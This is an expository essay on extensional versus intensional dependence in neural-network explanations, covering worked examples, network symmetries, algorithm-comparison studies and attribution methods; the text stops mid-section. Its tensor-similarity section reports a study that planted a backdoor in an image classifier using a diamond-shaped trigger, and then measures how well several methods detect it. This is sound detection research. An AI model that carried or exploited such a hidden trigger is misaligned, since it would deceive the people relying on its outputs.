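# Extensional and intensional dependence in explanations of neural networks

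## What does it mean for a network's output to depend on something?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input may encode a photograph or a sentence, and the output may encode a label or a guess at the next word. The network computes many intermediate numbers to get from one to the other. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the multipliers in its arithmetic, until the outputs are good enough, so no engineer decides what each intermediate number is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a trained network gets from its inputs to its outputs.

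Many claims in this field take the form "the output depends on X", where X may be an input, such as a word in a prompt, or a number that the network computes along the way. Dependence on an input is extensional, which means that the network's input-output function alone determines whether it holds. Dependence on an intermediate number is intensional, because whether it holds depends on how the particular network computes that function. Two networks can produce the same output for every input but compute it differently, so a claim about an internal dependence can be true of one and false of the other.

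### Functions as pairs and functions as rules

Mathematicians usually define a function as a set of pairs, each an input and its output. The squaring function on the counting numbers, for example, is the set of pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on. This set is the function's extension. Two functions with the same pairs are the same function, so f = g exactly when f(x) = g(x) for every x.

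Selinger (2008), in *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus*, contrasts this extensional view with an older one, on which a function is a rule, such as a formula, for calculating an output. Selinger calls two functions intensionally equal if they are defined by essentially the same formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* compares the rules x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1. Both give the same output for every number, so they have the same extension, but they differ as rules because only the second calculates x + 2 along the way. Selinger keeps the older notion because programmers and users also care how a program reaches its output, how long it takes and how much memory it uses, and the set of input-output pairs doesn't include that information.

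The word "essentially" in Selinger's definition is hard to make precise. Abramsky (2017), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, warns that the names "extensionality" and "intensionality" suggest a symmetry that does not exist. Extensionality has exact axioms, while intensionality has no agreed general framework and may mean nothing more than a failure of extensionality. The problem is smaller for neural networks than for rules in general, because a network has a definite list of parts and a definite formula for each, though one can still argue over how much of that detail matters.

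Abramsky gives a test for whether a function is extensional. Suppose F takes a program's code and returns a number. F is extensional if F(P) = F(Q) whenever the programs P and Q have the same input-output pairs. For example, a function that returns the program's output on input 5 is extensional, but one that counts the symbols in the code is not, since two programs that compute the same function can differ in length.

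The terms "extensional" and "intensional" come from logic. In 1892 Gottlob Frege observed that "the morning star" and "the evening star" designate the same planet but express different senses, which is why someone can learn something from being told that the morning star is the evening star. Frege also distinguished a function from its course of values (roughly, the record of which argument gets which value), as *Consider the* (2012), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, notes. *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* credits the definition of a function by its argument-value pairs to Dirichlet in 1829, and adds that until 1870 people thought it far too general to be useful. In 1941 Alonzo Church defined a function as "a rule of correspondence". His lambda calculus, a notation for writing such rules, can distinguish two expressions even when they yield the same pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia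 of Philosophy's *The λ-Calculus and Type Theory* describes this as representing functions in intension rather than in extension. In a 1947 book, Rudolf Carnap settled on the word "intension" for what a term means and "extension" for what it designates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, he in effect treated the intension of a predicate as an assignment of an extension to every complete description of how the world might be. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same creatures in the actual world, but they could have applied to different ones, so their intensions differ.

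Carnap's sense of "intensional" is too coarse to describe networks. Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 have the same intension in his sense as well as the same extension. Philosophers of language call a notion that distinguishes the two expressions "hyperintensional". Logicians and computer scientists who work on functions call the same notion "intensional", and interpretability researchers who use the word follow them. The closest philosophical theory of meaning is Yiannis Moschovakis's proposal that the sense of an expression is an algorithm for computing what the expression designates.

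"Intensional" is easily confused with "intentional", and Selinger's notes include a footnote saying that the s is deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about something, as a belief can be about Venus. In everyday use, an intention is a plan to act. Saying that an output depends intensionally on a neuron is a claim about arithmetic, and it doesn't imply that the network represents or wants anything.

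### Networks, graphs and interventions

In a feedforward network, values pass from input to output without loops. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the values that reach it by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A linear unit outputs the sum itself.

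A computational graph is a diagram of such a calculation. Its nodes hold values, and its edges show which values the network computes from which. An intermediate state is a value at a node between input and output, such as the activation of a neuron. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, read such a graph as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its parents. One of their examples is a network with thirteen variables: four inputs, two rows of four ReLU units and one output. To run the model, one starts with the input values and computes each remaining variable from its parents.

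A causal model also permits an intervention, which means setting an intermediate state to a chosen value and running the rest of the computation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit of XNOR gates, which return 1 if their two binary inputs match and 0 if they do not. Gate B1 compares inputs A1 and A2, gate B2 compares A3 and A4, and gate C compares B1 with B2. Suppose an experimenter replaces B2's function with the constant 1. A3 and A4 then no longer affect B2, but gate C works as before. Its output now equals B1, which is 1 exactly when A1 and A2 match.

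A bare set of input-output pairs has no B2 to hold fixed. Geiger and colleagues therefore distinguish the theory of recursive functions from computational models proper, and treat it as a mathematical device for capturing the computable functions extensionally.

### The two definitions

Let f be a function of n inputs, and let D be the domain, the set of inputs over which the claim is to hold. The output depends extensionally on input i if changing that input alone changes the value of the function for some setting of the others. In symbols, there are points a and b in D such that

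a_j = b_j for every j ≠ i, and f(a) ≠ f(b).

For intensional dependence the function is not enough, and one needs a network N with an intermediate state h. Write N(x) for the network's output on input x, and N[h←v](x) for its output on x after an intervention that sets h to v. The output depends intensionally on h, at input x, if setting h to another value changes it:

N[h←v](x) ≠ N(x) for some value v.

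Both definitions involve changing one thing and checking whether the output changes, and neither requires that every such change affect the output. Likewise, an arrow in Geiger and colleagues' diagrams means that a change at its tail "can (in some context)" bring about a change at its head. The two definitions agree for input nodes, because setting an input node to a new value is the same as feeding the network a new input. They differ only for the nodes between input and output, which belong to N and have no counterpart in f.

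Both definitions also require the user to choose a set of values. Extensional dependence is relative to the domain of inputs. The absolute value |x| depends on x over the real numbers, but not over {−3, 3}, where it is always 3. Extensional equality is also relative to a domain, and holds between two functions or networks when they give the same output on every input in it. Over the numbers from 0 upwards, |x| is extensionally equal to a function that returns x unchanged. Intensional dependence is relative to the values v that the experimenter is willing to write into h. These may be any numbers, or only those that h takes on some other input, as in an interchange intervention.

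### Two networks for the absolute value

Consider two small networks that each take one number x. They share a unit h = ReLU(x). Network A has a further unit g = ReLU(−x) and returns the sum:

A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = h + g.

Network B has instead a linear unit l = x, and returns

B(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x = 2h − l.

A and B both compute |x|. If x is zero or positive, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so A returns x + 0 = x and B returns 2x − x = x. If x is negative, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so A returns 0 − x = −x and B returns 0 − x = −x. A and B therefore give the same output for every real number, which makes them extensionally equal.

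At the input x = 3, both networks have h = 3 and output 3. Suppose we set h to 0 and compute the rest of the network as usual. In A, the other unit g is 0 at this input, so the output is 0 + 0 = 0. In B, the linear unit is still 3, so the output is 2·0 − 3 = −3. The networks also respond differently to an intervention at x = −3, where h is normally 0. If we set h to 3, its value at x = 3, the output is 3 + 3 = 6 in A and 2·3 + 3 = 9 in B.

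| Input | Intervention | Network A returns | Network B returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | none | 3 | 3 |
| x = 3 | h set to 0 | 0 | −3 |
| x = −3 | none | 3 | 3 |
| x = −3 | h set to 3 | 6 | 9 |

The output depends on h in both networks, but increasing h by one unit changes A's output by one and B's by two. h has the same formula in both networks and takes the same value on every input, so someone who recorded only h would collect identical data from A and B, no matter how many inputs they used. The networks differ in what the rest of the network computes from h, and one has to read the weights or intervene to find this difference.

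The result −3 reflects something true about B's ordinary operation. At x = 3 the linear unit contributes −3 to the output whether or not anyone intervenes, and on an undisturbed run h adds 6. The result could still be called an artefact, because no input to B produces h = 0 together with l = 3, so the intervention puts the network into a state it never reaches by itself. (The intervention on network A avoids this problem, since h = 0 and g = 0 is its state at x = 0.) This objection has some force, and it bears on which interventions an experimenter should use.

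The effect also occurs without real numbers or negative weights. The XNOR circuit returns 1 exactly when an even number of its four inputs are 1, which doesn't depend on how the inputs are paired. A circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and then compares the two results, therefore computes the same function. But the two circuits behave differently when we hold a gate fixed. If we hold B2 at 1 in the original circuit, the output shows whether A1 matches A2. If we hold the second circuit's A2-A4 gate at 1, the output shows whether A1 matches A3 instead.

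### Cancelling paths

In the absolute-value networks the output depends on the input and on the shared unit too, so the two notions differ only in degree. They can also give opposite verdicts. Take a network with two inputs that computes

y = x1 + x2 − x2,

with one node p that carries x2 and another node q that carries −x2, so that y = x1 + p + q. Let x1 = 4 and x2 = 7. Then p = 7, q = −7 and y = 4. Setting p to 0 gives y = 4 + 0 − 7 = −3. Setting q to 0 instead gives y = 4 + 7 + 0 = 11. The output depends on each of the two nodes, and this is so at every input, since any change to p alone or to q alone goes straight through to the sum.

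Yet the output does not depend on x2, because the function simplifies to y = x1. If x2 rises from 7 to 10, p rises to 10 and q falls to −10, so y stays at 4. By the chain rule, the slope of y with respect to x2 is the sum of the slopes along two paths, +1 and −1, which is 0. An intervention on p changes only one of these paths, while a change to x2 changes both, and the effects cancel.

A network that copies x1 to its output and ignores x2 computes the same function without nodes p and q, so knowing only the function gives no reason to suspect that they exist. Someone who found p, saw that it carries x2, and confirmed by intervention that the output depends on p might well conclude, wrongly, that the output depends on x2.

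The opposite mismatch is just as easy to build. Suppose a network receives a single bit x, copies it into three nodes, and outputs the majority value. The output always equals x, so it depends on x. But flipping any one copy leaves the output unchanged, because the other two still agree. The output therefore depends on the input but not on any of the three nodes that carry it, as long as the experimenter writes only bits and changes one copy at a time.

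### Which dependence an explanation has to get right

Neither kind of dependence can be inferred from the other. Under Abramsky's test, "Does the output depend on x2?" is an extensional question because it has the same answer for every network with the same function. "How far does the output fall at x = 3 when h goes to 0?" is not extensional, because the answer is 3 for network A and 6 for network B, which compute the same function. No number of input-output pairs can answer it. A complete description of a network, including its weights, does determine its function, because one can always run the network. But a list of the single nodes on which the output depends contains much less information. In the cancelling network, such a list suggests a dependence on x2 that does not exist, and in the network with three copies, it misses the dependence on x.

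An explanation such as "the network computes the absolute value" is equally true of A and B, just as "it sorts the list" is equally true of quicksort and mergesort. "It adds the positive part of x to the positive part of −x" correctly describes how A works. Applied to B, the same description gives the right output for every input but the wrong results for interventions. If we set h to 0 at x = 3, the description implies an output of 0, but B returns −3.

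Whether that error matters depends on what the explanation is for. It doesn't matter to someone who needs only the outputs on a known domain, but it matters a good deal to someone who plans to edit the network by changing h. It may also matter to someone who has checked the outputs on only part of the domain and hopes to infer the rest from the mechanism, since a network that copies x passes every test for |x| that uses no negative number. For Geiger and colleagues, a system implements a computation when interventions on the system have the same effects as matching interventions on a simpler causal model, a relation they call causal abstraction. Other researchers accept evidence that bears mostly on outputs. The disagreement is over whether an explanation of a network's mechanism has to get the extensional dependences right or the intensional ones.

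## How differently can two networks compute the same function?

Two networks that compute the same function may differ only in the order of their neurons, or they may run algorithms as different as quicksort and mergesort. To explain a network's intensional dependences correctly, we have to decide which of these differences matter. Reordering the neurons hardly changes the mechanism and using a different algorithm plainly does, but many real cases fall in between.

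### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Consider a network with one hidden layer, in which neuron j has incoming weights w_j, an outgoing weight a_j and a bias b_j (a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum). The network returns

f(x) = Σ_j a_j · σ(w_j · x + b_j),

where σ is the activation function, such as ReLU. If two neurons trade places and take their weights with them, the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so the output stays the same for every x. A layer of ten neurons has more than three million such orderings. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter-space symmetry as a transformation of the weights that preserves the network's function for every input and every setting of the weights. Reordering is the simplest example.

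A ReLU neuron also allows rescaling. Multiply its incoming weights and its bias by a positive number c, and its outgoing weight by 1/c. Its contribution to the output becomes

(a/c) · ReLU(c·(w·x + b)) = (a/c) · c · ReLU(w·x + b) = a · ReLU(w·x + b),

which is what it was before. The factor c can move outside the ReLU because a positive factor doesn't change the sign of w·x + b. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this property of ReLU positive homogeneity. Reordering works for any activation function, but as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, rescaling fails for the sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped functions that level off for large inputs.

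Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 2, no bias and an outgoing weight of 3. On the input 5, its activation is 10 and it contributes 30 to the output. Rescaling with c = 10 changes the weights to 20 and 0.3 and the activation to 100, but the contribution is still 30. Setting the activation to 0 removes this contribution in both versions. Setting it to 10 gives a contribution of 30 in the original and 3 in the rescaled version. An alignment map, the function that translates a network's states into the values of the variables in an explanation, can correct for this by dividing the rescaled activation by 10. For a reordered network, the map only has to use a different neuron. Few people would call either change a new mechanism, since every intervention on one version has an exact counterpart on the other. Rescaling the shared unit can't explain the difference between networks A and B for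 the absolute value, because setting that unit to 0 produced different outputs and zero stays zero under any rescaling.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states as a general rule that a quantity that changes under a function-preserving transformation is a property of the particular weights and not of the learned function. The rule sensibly excludes "neuron 17 has the largest incoming weights" as a claim about the function. But if "function-preserving transformation" includes replacing a network with any other that has the same outputs, the rule excludes all intensional dependences as well. Someone explaining a mechanism therefore has to specify which function-preserving changes the explanation may ignore, and these cannot be all of them.

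Two networks with the same architecture can compute the same function even if they differ by more than the order and scaling of their neurons. If two ReLU neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Outgoing weights of 5 and 0 therefore give the same output as 2.5 and 2.5, although the output depends on only one neuron in the first case and on both in the second. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) surveys work on such cases and cites a proof by Bui Thi Mai and Lampert that, for certain architectures, some weight settings have no hidden symmetries, meaning that any network of the same architecture that computes the same function is a reordered and rescaled copy. This result assumes a fixed architecture and agreement over a continuous range of inputs. But many tasks have a finite list of possible inputs, and researchers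 often compare networks of different shapes. In these cases, networks that compute the same function can differ much more.

### Six ways to recognise a permutation

To study larger differences it helps to have networks whose algorithms someone chose in advance. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built 600 of them. Each network receives ten numbers between 1 and 10 and has to decide whether they form a permutation, meaning that every number occurs exactly once. (With three numbers, [3, 1, 2] is a permutation and [1, 2, 2] is not.) Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for the task:

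| Group | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sorting | 1. Sort the list, subtract neighbours, and check that all the differences are equal |
| Sorting | 2. Sort in descending order, add each number's position to it, and check that all the results are equal |
| Sorting | 3. Sort, interleave the list with its own reverse, add neighbours, and check that all the sums are equal |
| Sorting | 4. Sort, and check that odd and even numbers alternate |
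| Counting | 5. Check whether two numbers are equal, add neighbours, and check that all the results are equal |
| Counting | 6. Replace each number by how many numbers in the list are smaller, and check for duplicates |

Sun and Toneva wrote the six programs in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses components called attention heads to move information between positions in its input. A compiler turned each program into transformer weights. Sun and Toneva then trained 100 variants of each compiled transformer. The variants had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads per layer, and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each input symbol) of 32 to 2,048 numbers. They trained each variant to respond to interchange interventions as the compiled original does, so that it would share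 the original's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

All 600 networks were more than 96% accurate, so they are only approximately extensionally equal. Two networks that each err on 4% of the test lists could disagree on as many as 8%. The procedures may not agree perfectly either. Taken literally, procedure 1 would accept a list of ten equal numbers, because all the differences would be 0.

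The congruity score measures whether two models use the same algorithm without anyone having to work out what the algorithm is. It starts from a distance between the models' representations, which are the activations they produce on a set of inputs. Sun and Toneva fit a linear map that predicts one model's representations from the other's, fit another in the opposite direction, and use the prediction error as the distance. To compare procedures P and Q, they proceed as follows:

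1. Draw two variants of P, called p and p*, and two variants of Q, called q and q*.
2. Add one point if p is at least as close to p* as it is to q.
3. Add one point if q is at least as close to q* as it is to p.
4. Repeat this n times, call the total number of points s, and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If P and Q are the same algorithm, p is as likely to be closer to q as to p*. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so s/n and the congruity are both near 1. If every variant is closer to the variant of its own algorithm than to the variant of the other, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

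Variants of the same procedure had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. If siblings won most comparisons, as one would expect, 0.43 means they won about 79% of them and 0.01 means about 99.5%. The intermediate value makes sense because the four sorting procedures share their first step and then diverge. Sun and Toneva suggest that congruity can serve as a graded measure, which would suit a question that often has no yes-or-no answer.

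Sun and Toneva also tested the congruity score on trained language models rather than hand-built ones. The task was indirect-object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, use the same circuit (the part of the network that produces the behaviour) for this task. The Pythia models, a family of open research models, share a different circuit across sizes. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by overwriting attention heads outside the circuit with the values those heads take when the two names are swapped. On 200 sentences, the average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

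The result agrees with the earlier circuit studies and held for models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, but it is weaker evidence than the permutation experiment. Models in one family also share their training data and most of their design, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. Two Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva offer only a conjecture about why. The scores are also hard to compare between experiments. Within GPT-2, Sun and Toneva measured a congruity of 0.48 between ordinary next-word prediction and naming a word's part of speech, which is higher than the average congruity between two ways of sorting a list.

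### What the congruity score assumes

The score rests on the assumption that a linear map can translate between the states of two networks if they run the same algorithm, but not if they run different ones. Sun and Toneva chose linear maps partly because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, and partly because linear regression takes little compute. They concede that a linear measure may work poorly for representations with more complicated geometry.

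The permutation experiment supports the assumption for networks whose training tied them to a compiled original. That training may have made networks with the same original more alike than networks that learned the same algorithm independently. Sun and Toneva also prove that similar representations imply similar algorithms up to an error term, but the error grows with the variety of implementations each algorithm allows, so the theorem guarantees little for a very loosely specified algorithm.

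Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulated non-linear ones. They found that networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. Networks that withstand noise in their weights had less freedom and had to use task-specific representations. A large distance between two networks may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice among representations that serve the function equally well. Congruity allows for this by comparing each distance with the distance between siblings, but the correction works only if the siblings vary as much as independently trained networks would.

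### The clock and the pizza

Hand-built networks show that several algorithms can solve the same task, but not that training produces them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learned addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 59. Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The embedding of a is E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k.

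The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described in earlier work, adds the angles of the two inputs. It uses identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, so the network has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, and attention can do this. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit, and picks the highest:

Q_clock = cos(w(a + b − c)).

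This is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59.

The pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction gives half the angle of the sum, or the exact opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. Doubling the angle gives the right answer in both cases. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The logits are

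Q_pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

A twelve-hour clock face shows the difference. Both 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 give 1. The numbers 0 and 1 sit at 0° and 30°, so their midpoint is at 15°, 0.97 of the way from the centre to the rim. The numbers 10 and 3 sit at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint is also at 15°, but only 0.26 of the way to the rim. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1, in both cases, but the pizza algorithm assigns the answer a much lower logit for 10 + 3. When two numbers sit opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction.

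With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close, and networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly small changes in E_a and E_b affect the logits. In the pizza algorithm they have the same effect, because the logits depend only on the average of E_a and E_b. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for a network with constant attention, which they identified as using the pizza algorithm, and 33.36% for one with ordinary attention, which they identified as using the clock algorithm. Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct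 answer depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. After they isolated a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, while the clock formula accounted for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these two designs. As attention grew stronger, networks shifted from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to shift. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met the criterion for a circle, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the non-circular solutions for later study.

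A clock network and a pizza network give the same answer to every sum but produce different logits, so whether they are extensionally equal depends on what one counts as the output. Distance irrelevance uses only logits on ordinary inputs, so it detects an extensional difference at the level of logits. Gradient symmetricity involves changes to the embeddings, which are intermediate states, so it concerns intensional dependence. Zhong and colleagues treat the extra factor in the logits, rather than the circuit that produces it, as the defining feature of the pizza algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they also confirmed the doubling step by running that block of neurons on all possible inputs, without examining how it works. The pizza description is therefore intensional about the network as a whole but extensional about one of its main parts.

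### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder restricts the answer to an evenly spaced set of numbers, or coset, and the answer is the one number the two cosets share.

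A prime such as 59 has no factors to divide by, but McCracken and colleagues find that networks do something similar with approximate cosets. Each neuron responds to numbers that lie near one another on a circle of a particular frequency. Neurons of several frequencies add to the logits, and only the correct answer gets strong support from all of them. They report this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention, and the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. They compare this to breadth-first search, which visits the nodes of a graph in order of distance whether the program stores them in a queue or a linked list. On this view, clocks and pizzas may well have different circuits, but those circuits implement the same algorithm.

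Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the circuits differ in the way Zhong and colleagues supposed. They treat each first-layer neuron as a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. If both waves have the same phase in every neuron, the layer's states for one frequency fill a disc, as the pizza algorithm requires. If the phases are independent, the states form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case yields the circle that the clock algorithm requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled clock and one labelled pizza, and found the disc in both, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation in each. They found a torus in a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

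This is strong evidence that the clock-labelled network doesn't add angles cleanly before its ReLU neurons act. The differences in logits and gradients remain, since they arise over the whole path from embeddings to output, while the disc describes one layer. The two papers also aren't independent, since all five people who wrote the earlier one worked on the later one.

Much of the dispute disappears once each claim comes with a level of description:

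| Level of description | Are clock-labelled and pizza-labelled networks the same? |
|---|---|
| The predicted answer | Yes |
| Approximate cosets at several frequencies | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the first layer's states | Yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, though other designs differ |
| Logits, and their response to changes in the embeddings | No, according to Zhong and colleagues |
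| Individual weights | No |

The remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns how well the clock formula describes real networks. Whether the networks have the same mechanism depends on which of these rows is meant. Sun and Toneva face the same issue, and say that the level at which congruity compares two models depends entirely on how one generates the variants. If the variants differ only in unused attention heads, the score reflects a fairly detailed level. With a pool that included every realisation of approximate cosets, clocks and pizzas would count as variants of each other.

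### Tensor similarity

At the coarsest level, networks count as the same whenever they compute the same function. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose tensor similarity, a measure that works at this level, although they describe it as a way to verify that two networks "execute identical internal logic". It applies to networks with bilinear layers, which multiply two weighted sums where an ordinary network would apply a function such as ReLU. The output of a bilinear layer is a polynomial in the inputs, and its coefficients can be calculated from the weights. The weights may store x1·x2 and x2·x1 separately, so the method first averages over the order of the factors. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two networks' coefficients, adjusted to match how well the outputs would agree on normally distributed random inputs. The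 score lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

By design, the measure doesn't change under reordering or rescaling. It also doesn't depend on how many neurons carry out a computation, or in which layer. For example, one network can compute x1² − x2² with a single hidden unit, (x1 + x2)·(x1 − x2), and another with two units, x1·x1 and x2·x2, whose values it subtracts. Both networks compute the same polynomial, so their tensor similarity is 1. But setting the x1·x1 unit to 0 makes the second network return −x2², while setting the first network's only unit to any value makes that value the output for every input. Tensor similarity therefore measures extensional equality, apart from the scale factor. Researchers could learn more about mechanism by applying it to matching parts of two networks, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name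 as a next step.

The guarantee is clearest for a single layer. In deeper networks, a full average over the order of factors takes too much computation, so the method averages within each layer instead. A network can compute x1²·x2² as a product of two squares or as the square of a product, and averaging within layers gives these two versions different coefficients even though they compute the same function.

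Tensor similarity is calculated without input data, so it can detect changes that a test set misses. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers from photographs, then planted a backdoor by adding a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelling those images as 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. To test how well each measure detected the backdoor, they took the average similarity between copies of the network that both had the backdoor or both lacked it, and subtracted the average similarity between copies with it and copies without it. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a gap of only 0.09. Using images with the diamond raised the gap to 0.62, but a tester would have to know the trigger in advance. Comparing the weights directly gave 0.15. Tensor similarity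 gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the part of the function that scores the digit 9.

The same approach worked for gradual changes. A bilinear layer trained on addition modulo 113 jumped from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen sums, but tensor similarity showed that its function kept changing well after the jump. The logits took longer to settle than the predicted answers.

These results come from small models, the largest a two-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters. They give stronger evidence that the method detects changes than of which components cause those changes. Most current networks aren't polynomials, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues doubt that any efficient measure for such networks could be both independent of data and unaffected by weight symmetries. To find out whether two ordinary networks compute the same function, researchers mostly have to run both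 on a sample of inputs and compare the outputs.

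## What can input-output behaviour alone establish?

Someone who can run a network but can't look inside it can still learn a good deal about how its outputs depend extensionally on its inputs. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode. It can change only the postcode and run the model again. If the decision changes, the output depends on the postcode, whatever anyone later discovers about the model's internals. The bank can also measure how much the score changes, or look for the smallest change to an application that would turn a refusal into an approval.

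Looking inside a network can mislead when the question is whether its output depends extensionally on an input. The network x1 + x2 − x2 uses x2 in its computation, but varying x2 never changes the output. One changed output is enough to prove that a dependence exists, but ruling one out from behaviour alone requires tests that cover the whole domain.

### Implementation invariance

A yes or no is often too coarse, so researchers have developed attribution methods, which give each input feature a score. Many of these methods compare the actual input with a baseline, an uninformative input such as a black image, and divide the change in output among the features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed that attribution methods should satisfy the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any two networks that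 give equal outputs for all inputs. By Abramsky's test, an attribution that satisfies this axiom is an extensional function of the network.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't refer to implementation details. They add that a network with more parameters than it needs may be able to represent one function with two sets of weights, and the random starting point of training may determine which set it ends up with. They think an explanation shouldn't depend on which set that is. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) applies their axiom to interactions between inputs. It points out that a method that reads interactions from a network's first layer breaks the axiom, since two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

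The method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the slope of the output along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The averaging matters because the slope at the input alone can miss an influence. For example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. The average slope along the path from 0 to 2 is ½, so the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1. Integrated gradients add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness. They also satisfy implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function have the same slopes.

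Older methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), work backwards through the layers and use ratios of differences instead of slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues show that these methods break the axiom with two networks of the form

F(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)),
G(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

F and G compute the same function. If x1 is at least 1, the input to the outer ReLU is the same in both. If x1 is less than 1, that input is negative in F and negative or zero in G, so both return 0.

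Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), where both networks return 1. Along the straight path between them, the output stays at 0 for the first half, then has slope 1 in x1 and −1 in x2. Integrated gradients therefore gives x1 a score of 3 · ½ = 1.5 and x2 a score of −½. With ratios of differences, the scores depend on the outer ReLU's input. In F, this input rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises by 1, so each contribution is halved. In G, it rises from 0 to 1, so each contribution counts in full.

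| Method | Scores of x1 and x2 in F | Scores of x1 and x2 in G |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Ratios of differences | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

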